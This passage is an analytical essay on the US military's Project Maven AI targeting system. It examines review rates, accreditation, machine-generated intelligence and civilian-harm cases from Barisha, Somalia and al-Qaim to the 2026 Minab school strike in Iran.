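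The goal looks less alarming if most of the decisions are dismissals. Suppose a cell of 20 dismisses 900 false or unimportant detections at 20 seconds each, which takes five of its 20 hours of labour. The other 15 hours leave nine minutes for each of the 100 targets it keeps, and a commander has 36 seconds to approve each one. The time per target therefore depends heavily on the share of decisions that are dismissals, which the stated goal does not specify. Quick dismissals are also risky, since some of the 900 will be real launchers.

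Real operations have apparently not reached this rate. Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them, or about 42 and 208 an hour. The comparison is rough because "process" could mean anything from listing a target to approving a strike on it, but the goal is still almost five times the higher figure.

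Manson quotes an officer who described his review as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which gives some idea of how such a pace feels. He was an artillery targeter who had started out as a sceptic. GZERO Media reports that by the time he was clicking through potential targets, he had little insight into why the software had flagged them.

This sounds like automation bias, but a careful reviewer would also accept nearly everything from a detector that was nearly always right. The older accuracy figure gives some reason for concern. If 60 percent of the boxes were correct, three in a row would all be correct about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and ten in a row less than 1 percent of the time. An officer who regularly accepted long runs therefore either had a much better detector than the one in the Bloomberg report or was letting errors through. Mixing known false boxes in with the real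 ones would show whether the officer was catching errors.

### The mapping agency's labels and accreditation

The corps used the detectors, and from January 2023 NGA was in charge of building them. In 2022 the Pentagon had begun to split Project Maven between NGA and its own Chief Digital and AI Office. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reports that the AI office's share was stuck that October because Congress had passed only a temporary budget. Under the arrangement that followed, NGA produced the vision models, while the AI office paid for the licences and managed the text functions of Maven Smart System, the platform on which soldiers accepted the models' detections.

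Kraus writes that the agency's leader from 2022 was at first sharply sceptical of Maven but was fully convinced of its value within a few years. This must be Whitworth, who told the GEOINT Symposium, a geospatial intelligence conference, in May 2025 that he had been director for three years.

Much of the work was labelling, on a scale far beyond the 150,000 images that Maven had in December 2017. In August 2024 Whitworth announced a call for contractors worth more than $700 million, and Breaking Defense (2024) quotes him calling it the largest request for data labelling in the US government. By one estimate on NGA's website, the whole world had spent about $800 million on labelling two years earlier. The agency has also been looking at ways to turn the observations that analysts already record into labels, which would be cheaper and would draw on the analysts' expertise.

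The agency has also tried to shorten the wait for new models. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER, which lets a unit in the field train a model for its own needs in hours or days instead of months. Floyd said in 2018 that his team could already retrain a detector in about a day, although building a model for a new kind of object is harder than correcting an existing one.

NGA began a pilot scheme to accredit vision models in the same month as the labelling call. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a program's model development and its test procedures. A well-documented model can still fail, however, when the camera or the terrain changes. The agency also developed criteria for a "model card", usually a short document on a model's training data, uses and limits.

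By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven used and one from another intelligence organisation. By comparison, the team had chosen two dozen algorithms for Ukraine alone. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be quick and repeatable so that other organisations would volunteer for it.

In the same speech, he said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but that the best way to measure the year was by how quickly the models reached a conclusion. That delay had fallen by 80 percent in a year. The added speed is useful to a unit chasing a moving launcher, but it is not evidence that the models can tell combatants from civilians, which a detector often cannot do from the pixels.

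### Reports that no analyst has touched

In June 2025 Whitworth said that some of the agency's intelligence products now reached readers without any human work on them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that these carry a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The label shows whether software interpreted the image or only sent the product out. The software that makes the product also fills in the label. NGA would not release an example.

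Whitworth thought commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know when a product was made entirely by machine, so that they could ask more questions. Labeling these products is better than leaving readers to guess, but it shifts the job of checking from an analyst who could see the image to a reader who may see only the product. Nobody has shown that such a label makes readers more careful, and the West Point cadets were swayed by a label that had nothing to do with accuracy.

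The volume of detections makes such products hard to avoid. Whitworth told the symposium that the agency had to sift through millions of detections a day. Reviewing one million at 72 seconds each would take 20,000 hours, or 2,500 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At 3.6 seconds each, it would still take 125 analysts. Many detections must be repeats of the same parked truck and need not all be reviewed. Still, people can examine only a fraction of the detections, and software, or a rule someone has written for it, must determine which ones they see.

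Whitworth named targeting as a field in which a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check," which is weaker than a rule that a human must always check. He did not say that anyone had attacked something based on a machine-made report, and such a report is not itself a target. For some products, the human review that Google described in 2018 is now optional.

NGA also aims to supply vision models to the armed services "for use on autonomous systems". It does not say on the page whether those systems would carry weapons.

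### The 2026 transfer and the new users

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget. CSIS reports that the memo gave the department 30 days to move oversight of the system fully to the Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop (2026) describes almost two dozen instructions, due by the end of September, which included moving the system's administration and support from NGA to a program office inside the AI office. The Pentagon's research and engineering branch was to replace NGA as authorizing official, which formally approves a system for use. The order concerns the platform, so NGA will apparently still make the vision models.

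According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo said the change would enable rigorous standards for testing and evaluation and create clear lines of accountability for performance. This suggests that neither was probably in place already. If the AI office does set standards, outsiders would benefit most from a current accuracy figure, along with the object, place and weather it applies to and whether it measures precision or recall.

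The platform has spread far beyond the unit that developed it. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps signed a licence that opened it to every command, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, and that it had replaced their manual process for filing situation reports. Many of the new users therefore probably do no targeting work.

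Most new Maven users will lack the 18th Airborne Corps's years of exercises with engineers working beside them. Blanco (2026) writes enthusiastically about Maven in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army article about another headquarters, V Corps, and calls it a "digital spotter". But Maj. Jeffrey Wilson, V Corps's operations research officer, warned in the same article that AI tools can give inconsistent or unusable results if a unit has not fitted them to the way it works. The soldiers at Fort Bragg had learned to recognise a failing algorithm and switch it off. A new user with a licence and online training materials may not know that switching it off is sometimes right.

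## Strikes aided by detection in Syria, Somalia and Iraq

Switching off a failing detector protects a unit from false detections, but people can still kill civilians after a correct detection. On the night of October 26, 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in north-western Syria. Most of their surveillance cameras were pointing at the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

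This account comes from *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

The vehicle was a van carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand and some use of his left.

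NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives a timeline from a confidential military report that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a crossroads where American forces had fought combatants moments before. The van turned onto the road to the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept going. When the men ran, the aircraft fired again.

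NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. At that speed the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, so the troops had roughly ten times as long to watch it as the driver had to understand the warning.

Central Command classified the three men as enemy combatants. Its spokesman said the van had accelerated toward the helicopter after the warning shots, and the men had then run toward the compound without raising their hands, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). But the men had not opened fire, and the military found no evidence that they had weapons. A pilot took secondary explosions in the van to mean it was carrying explosives, but the military could not establish what had exploded, according to its report.

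The investigators did not speak to Barakat. An analyst recommended writing a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. After NPR's reporting, Central Command began another review to decide whether the men were civilians. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) quoted Central Command as saying it was "nearing the end" of that review. The Pentagon never released the results, according to Shabibi.

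### From "vehicle" to "threat"

Maven's detection at Barisha would count as correct on a benchmark, since the software found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. Shabibi describes Maven as helping the military to recognize "enemy personnel and vehicles", but people decided that the van was an enemy's, and nothing public suggests that the software labelled it that way.

They had some reason for suspicion. Fighters had just been at the same crossroads, and Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that militants who did not belong to Islamic State had headed to the scene. The driver's failure to stop was much weaker evidence. Dana Pittard, a retired major general who thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, told NPR that a driver who sees a shot fired in the dark might well speed up.

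Suppose that 30 percent of the vehicles near such a raid carry fighters, and that 90 percent of fighters and 60 percent of civilians keep driving in the first few seconds after a burst of fire in the dark.

- Vehicles with fighters that keep driving: 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%
- Vehicles with civilians that keep driving: 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%
- Chance that a vehicle that keeps driving carries fighters: 27 ÷ (27 + 42) = about 39%

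With these invented numbers, a driver's failure to stop after warning shots raises the estimated chance of a threat only from 30 to 39 percent. The shots would be a better test if drivers had time to understand them, because more civilians would then stop.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who led several studies of civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call the Barisha strike a misidentification. American forces had made this kind of mistake before. Thomas Gregory, a political scientist, reviewed hundreds of military reports on Iraqi civilians they had targeted and found that soldiers had mostly misread innocent behaviour as hostile intent.

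It is hard to say how much of the harm the detection caused. Without it, the van might have driven past unnoticed, or might have surprised the soldiers at close range and drawn their fire. The detection could also have protected the men if the soldiers had used the extra time to warn the driver sooner.

It is not certain that Maven's vehicle was this van. McKenzie called the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent", so there was probably at least one other. The evidence for the link is Manson's reporting and Shabibi's reading of it, and Central Command does not seem to have confirmed the link.

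### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the full article, gives the figures from which the deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated.

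| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, about 35 more than the earlier strikes did. The remaining 19 or so correspond to the increase in deaths per strike.

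The higher rate could be partly or wholly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had not changed and strikes were independent, a gap this large would still occur roughly one time in four.

The result also depends on the starting date. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites an older Airwars report that covers whole presidencies. Airwars recorded 67 American actions under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, with 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 actions in Donald Trump's first term, with 134 to 174 alleged deaths. Using the lower counts, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Most of Trump's first term came after Maven's arrival, so someone using this longer baseline could argue that strikes became less deadly for civilians.

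The counts of 64 and 153 could each be too high or too low. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, whereas the US military has confirmed five deaths. Airwars draws on local news and social media as well as official statements, which is sensible when the military admits so little, but several countries' forces have bombed Somalia, so these sources may attribute a strike to the wrong one. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* cautions that a Somali official who mentions "international partners" may not mean Americans, and notes that officials have passed off covert American strikes as someone else's.

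### Looser rules and other causes

Maven arrived in 2017, the same year the US loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia. The Intercept (2020) dates the change to March, when Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more, according to Bot Mutiny.

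These changes could easily explain a rise in both strikes and deaths per strike. A commander who needs less certainty will approve more attacks, and a larger share of them will go wrong. The new rules were in force for about nine months of Shabibi's "before" period. This makes the two periods more alike, so the rules may have had a larger effect than the table shows.

The campaign's later history is better evidence that policy sets the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years (about 6 a year), 219 in Trump's first four (about 55 a year), 51 in Joe Biden's four (about 13 a year) and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term (well over 100 a year). Strikes in Somalia fell by three quarters under Biden, even though Maven's models improved and spread throughout his term.

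Strikes in Somalia rose again after Defense Secretary Hegseth lifted a requirement for White House approval of strikes outside designated war zones. A spokeswoman for Africa Command, which runs the campaign, linked the rise to that directive, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The command also stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, so outsiders now have less data to compare.

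Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in those four countries. Reporters linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorize a strike and how much harm a commander may accept. Strikes at night or in the early morning caused especially many casualties.

Maven could still have increased the number of strikes, since forces with permission to attack still need targets. Bot Mutiny reports Shabibi's point that one of the program's goals was to find more targets faster. But it is doubtful that the software could have contributed much at first, since the operators in Somalia soon disconnected it. According to Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new and uncertain terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. Shabibi does not say that these figures come from Somalia.

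One well-documented strike after Maven's introduction was largely a human error. The Intercept (2023) reports that in April 2018 an American task force killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for a man. Maven's early software also had trouble telling men, women and children apart, so it might not have corrected the mistake. Whether the software was running that day is apparently not public.

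Shabibi acknowledges these limits. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate about the timing, but many readers will infer that AI caused the rise. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, also seems right, though the Somali figures do not show that Maven increased harm either.

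In reply to Shabibi, Palantir said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no figures.

### More than 85 targets in one night

On the night of February 2, 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in response to a drone attack that had killed three US troops in Jordan. The targets included command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the US military's first such statement about individual strikes.

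"We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. Used this way, the software narrows the search by marking places for analysts to start with. Central Command has said that analysts then vetted the targets and staff made a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians an attack would harm. The number of places the software marked does not seem to be public, which makes it hard to tell how selective the vetting was. If people approved 85 of 100 marked places, the vetting was probably light, but if they approved 85 of 10,000, they rejected nearly everything.

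One strike that night destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away and died. He had stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), an investigation by The Independent and Airwars. Local reports said the strikes also killed up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed force.

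The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) acknowledges that an air strike in al-Qaim that night killed one man. Airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. The military sent the family a letter of condolence and was still considering a payment at the time of the report. The man's brother says the family received no payment.

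Central Command told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody recorded how the target was found, but then the lack of any indication would be very weak evidence that AI was not used. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implied the military could not trace the information behind a strike.

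Central Command also found no errors in the vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. A civilian could still die without such an error because the estimate is a forecast. If each of 85 strikes had a 1 percent chance of killing a civilian, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one strike would do so is 1 − 0.99⁸⁵, or about 57 percent. A staff that finds and strikes more targets therefore has to make each strike safer to keep total harm from rising.

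Al-Rawi's death differs from those at Barisha in that nobody seems to have mistaken him for a fighter. The missile was aimed at the car, and he was too close to it. A detector monitoring the street might have found him, but if he came outside only seconds before the impact, the missile may already have been in the air.

### The case that detection protects civilians

People working without Maven have also killed civilians. American officials first said that the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, but The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one family. *Secret Document Reveals US Covered Up Evidence of Civilian Deaths*, published by Truthout, identifies the dead as Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine relatives, seven of them children. Ahmadi had been collecting water for people in need, a routine part of his work that the military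 mistook for a threat. An Airwars investigation describes a large explosion after the strike that seemed to confirm that the car held munitions. Officials later judged that a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause.

A detector would probably not have corrected the main mistake. It might have labelled Ahmadi's car a "car", as it labelled the van at Barisha a vehicle, but neither label would show what the driver intended. It might have detected the children while the analysts were watching the car, as it detected the shepherd an analyst had been slow to notice.

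This seems to be the best use of detection for protecting civilians, because false alarms are much less dangerous than in a search for targets. Mistaking another object for a launcher can get people killed, but wrongly detecting a person beside a launcher leads only to a second look, or at worst a delay in which the launcher escapes. The operator could therefore set the confidence threshold very low and accept many false alarms. The software would not have to tell civilians from fighters either, because any unexpected person is a reason to look again. It is not publicly known whether anyone has run Maven on the Kabul video in this way.

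Advocates also point to friendly fire. Kraus reports that a leading member of the Maven team saw American forces attack their own side in 2011. "An algorithm would never have taken that shot," he told Manson 14 years later, because it could have recognized patterns that people missed. He added that the machine "can't be worse than a human". This is wrong as a general claim, since Maven's own detector did worse than soldiers at identifying tanks in the test that Manson reported. But friendly fire is a promising case for software because an army can know where its own units are and mark them on the map, though it has no comparable record of every family in a town.

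In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on thousands of incidents to examine how AI could reduce harm to civilians. Lewis is the adviser who criticized the Barisha strike. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly forces there. Software could catch some errors of this kind by comparing the threat's reported location with the point the pilot is about to attack, without having to judge who is a fighter.

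Detection could therefore prevent many civilian deaths if most victims are bystanders whom nobody saw, but it would do much less for people like the men at Barisha, whom the troops saw clearly and misjudged.

The effect of detection on civilian deaths also depends on what the military builds the software to do. Inside Story's review of Manson's book concludes that the team wanted better targeting mainly to save soldiers' lives and does not seem to have given much attention to civilian casualties. Kraus points out that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. Total civilian deaths could then rise even if each strike became safer. In Somalia, for example, strikes rose from 64 to 153. Keeping civilian deaths at 25 would have required deaths per strike to fall by nearly 60 percent, from 0.39 to 0.16.

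### Records that would decide the matter

Marcus, in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, written the day after a strike on a school in Iran, argues that nobody will know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies collateral damage empirically. Such a study would need a record of each strike that includes:

- whether software first found the target, with the model's version, the label, the confidence score and the saved image;
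- what the analyst did with the label, how long that took, and what other evidence pointed to the target;
- the rules in force and the rank of the officer who approved the attack;
- the expected number of civilian casualties, and the actual number after interviews and, where possible, a visit.

Researchers would also need the detections that analysts rejected. If analysts rejected nine out of ten detections like the van at Barisha, a list of strikes would not show how many their review had screened out.

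The fairest comparison would be between strikes with and without Maven in the same months and region, under the same rules. Even then, units might use the software mostly for difficult targets, which would make it look worse than it is. Researchers would also need about 600 strikes in each group, far more than the 85 strikes of February 2024. That number would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harm in 14 percent of strikes and harm in 20 percent, at the usual significance level.

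A replay test would be quicker. The military could run current detectors on stored video of past strikes, including Kabul, al-Qaim and many strikes that harmed nobody, and count how often the software found a bystander before launch and how often it raised a false alarm. The testers should not know which strikes caused harm. This would measure only whether the software can detect people in time, but that is its advocates' best claim.

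Some of the records needed to study how targeting technology affects civilian harm should already exist. Since December 2023, the Department of Defense has required commands to archive accurate data on their operations as far as practicable, and to identify the causes of civilian harm. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that the military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2018, would be an obvious place for this research. The Trump administration has sought to close the center, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers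 Curb Civilian Casualties?*, but needs Congress to change the law first.

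## The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began the war on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That was about twelve times as many targets as they had struck in Iraq and Syria on the night al-Rawi died. Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure of more than 1,000 at a briefing two days later, which the Pentagon published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

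The pace fell after the first day. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, put the total at nearly 2,000 on March 3, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*. Caine's count had passed 11,000 by March 31, according to a transcript published by Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). It had passed 13,000 by April 8, according to Associated Press' *Hegseth says U.S. military has done its part 'for now'* (2026). The figure for March 11 comes from the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

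| Date | Targets struck so far | Average time between targets since the last count |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| March 3 | nearly 2,000 | 3 to 4 minutes |
| March 11 | 5,500 | about 3 minutes |
| March 31 | over 11,000 | about 5 minutes |
| April 8 | over 13,000 | about 6 minutes |

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a later total. The true number is probably higher by now, because the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that hostilities were continuing at the end of June, despite a ceasefire on April 7.

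### What each part of the system contributed

Five people told the Washington Post that the American and Israeli militaries were both using Maven. The Post reports that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A suggested target could have come from a record that an analyst wrote in 2012, a launcher that a detector found that morning, or a pattern that a language model found across many reports.

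Most of the first day's targets probably came from old records. Caine said that the attack followed months and in some cases years of planning against "this particular target set". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. But a former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, so planners did not need a detector to find most of them.

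The evidence that AI was used for data fusion and weapon matching is fairly good but general. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said that the first 1,000 strikes were "not exclusively down to AI". She said AI helped search the data, suggest targets and pair each with a suitable weapon. It isn't publicly known how often officers rejected the suggested weapon.

Computer vision probably mattered most for targets that move. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", according to Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. Defense Secretary Hegseth defined a dynamic strike as one in which the pilot receives a new target during the flight, such as a launcher or a troop formation. A detector running on drone video could have found many of these, but so could radar, an intercepted signal or a person watching a screen. A strike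 would also count as dynamic if the pilot was diverted to a building already on a target list. Detectors may also have helped to confirm some fixed sites, so the dynamic share, about 31 percent, is only a rough guide to how often computer vision could have helped.

The main language model was Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Two people familiar with its use told the Post that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. An anonymous NGA official, quoted in Manson's book and cited by CSIS, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

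The number of strikes doesn't show such a gain. American forces struck an average of 333 targets a day up to the ceasefire, about a fifteenth of Manson's figure of 5,000 a day for Maven with language models. Aircraft, missiles or approvals presumably limited the pace. Language models may have saved a lot of staff time without adding many strikes.

The Pentagon was also trying to get rid of Claude at the time. In a lawsuit filed on March 9, Anthropic cited reports that the department had used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran within hours of acting against the company.

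| Part of the system | Documented for this war | Assumed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared target lists | Planners used them for the opening strikes | Their share of all targets |
| Data fusion | Maven combined intelligence, and suggested and ranked targets | How many suggestions were new |
| Computer vision | No specific detection made public | That it found mobile launchers, and how many |
| Weapon matching | AI helped pair targets with weapons | How often officers overruled it |
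| Language models | Claude helped identify points of interest | How much time it saved, and who checked its output |

### Old records and live images

Live video is current, but a vehicle labelled as a launcher in it may be a decoy or a crane lorry. A building in a database can also be a wrong target if its use has changed since an analyst correctly labelled it. A detector would not catch that change, because it would correctly label a school that was once a barracks as a "building".

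Suppose that one military site in 500 passes into civilian use each year. A list of 500 sites that was accurate at the start but went unchecked for ten years would then include about ten civilian sites. The rate is invented, but errors would build up at any rate above zero, and better detection of vehicles would not remove them.

The human check therefore has to be different too. For a fixed site, an analyst needs to compare a recent image with the one behind the original entry and find out who uses the place now, and usually has days or weeks to do it. For a launcher, the analyst needs to check what it is, whether it is still there and who is standing near it, often within minutes. Manson describes a case in Ukraine in which Americans reported a mobile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. At 30 kilometres an hour, a launcher could have driven nine kilometres in that time.

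Software can help with fixed sites, mainly by comparing images rather than finding objects. In tests by Lai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was far better at identifying what had changed between two overhead images than at working out what a whole site was for. Such a model might usefully report that a compound had gained a wall and three gates, but a person would still have to find out that it had become a school.

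According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of a CNN report, analysts before the war updated the records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order made sense for protecting American troops, since launchers can fire at them, but it meant that the targets with the oldest information were checked least.

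### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school had begun calling parents to collect their children. One father told the Post that he was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck, and that he later identified the bodies of his two sons, aged 7 and 8. (Many reports call it a girls' school.)

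Iranian officials first reported at least 175 deaths. State media later put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen (2026) in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An October Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

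The missiles apparently hit what the planners had aimed at. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times in March that, according to its preliminary findings, the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates. One person told the Post that the building was on the approved list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two.

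The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door. Using satellite images, the Times found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and the Post dates the wall to 2015. Workers also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The targeting data was therefore at least ten years out of date in the most important respect.

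A US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, a second-hand account of reporting on the inquiry. According to Aydogan, CNN's source said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes and that the finding never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same event.

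Staff also reviewed the building in later years without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had kept revalidating the school as a target. These reviews were worse than no review at all, because each one presumably made the entry seem more reliable to the next reader.

The last safeguard was a set of alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software that warned when information needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

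Such mistakes can happen without AI. According to the Times, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires whatever software the planners used.

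### What is known about Maven's role

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. By the autumn, according to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery had all contributed to the strike. Zee News reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to identify old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not do. There was no evidence that the software had malfunctioned or had decided on its own to attack the school.

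Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company later developed tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. This suggests that Maven had no such function, or only a weak one, when the war began.

Both sides could be right, because software can work as its maker intended while its users trust it to do something else. If staff took the absence of a warning in Maven to mean the data was sound, they made an error of omission.

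This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders saw warnings and bypassed them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the target-development software but not in Maven, so some people saw them and others did not. Or perhaps so many old entries carried alerts that commanders stopped paying attention to them, as people do with a detector that raises too many false alarms. The public accounts do not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

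It is not publicly known whether Maven suggested or ranked the school as a target, or whether it displayed the age of the data. No public evidence suggests that a computer-vision model picked out the building, and the case looks much more like a failure of record-keeping than of object detection.

The Pentagon's report might answer these questions, but it had apparently not been released by early December. The military had evidence almost at once that a missile had hit the site of the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), and within a week its first reviews indicated American responsibility. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the full investigation in April, and the command has held it since. One official told Cohen that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed more study. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned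 to wait until after the November midterms. The Russian news digest *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), citing The Atlantic, reported on November 22 that the Pentagon had still not given a cause.

As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the review. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the investigation's final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may achieve little, because the Pentagon still calls the investigation ongoing, although officials say it has been nearly finished for months.

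Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible. The United States has denied the mission's claims.

### The argument over tempo

Officials and Palantir argue that the software takes over clerical work and leaves the judgements to people. Cooper has said it cuts processing from hours or days to seconds, while people make the final decisions. CSIS similarly writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

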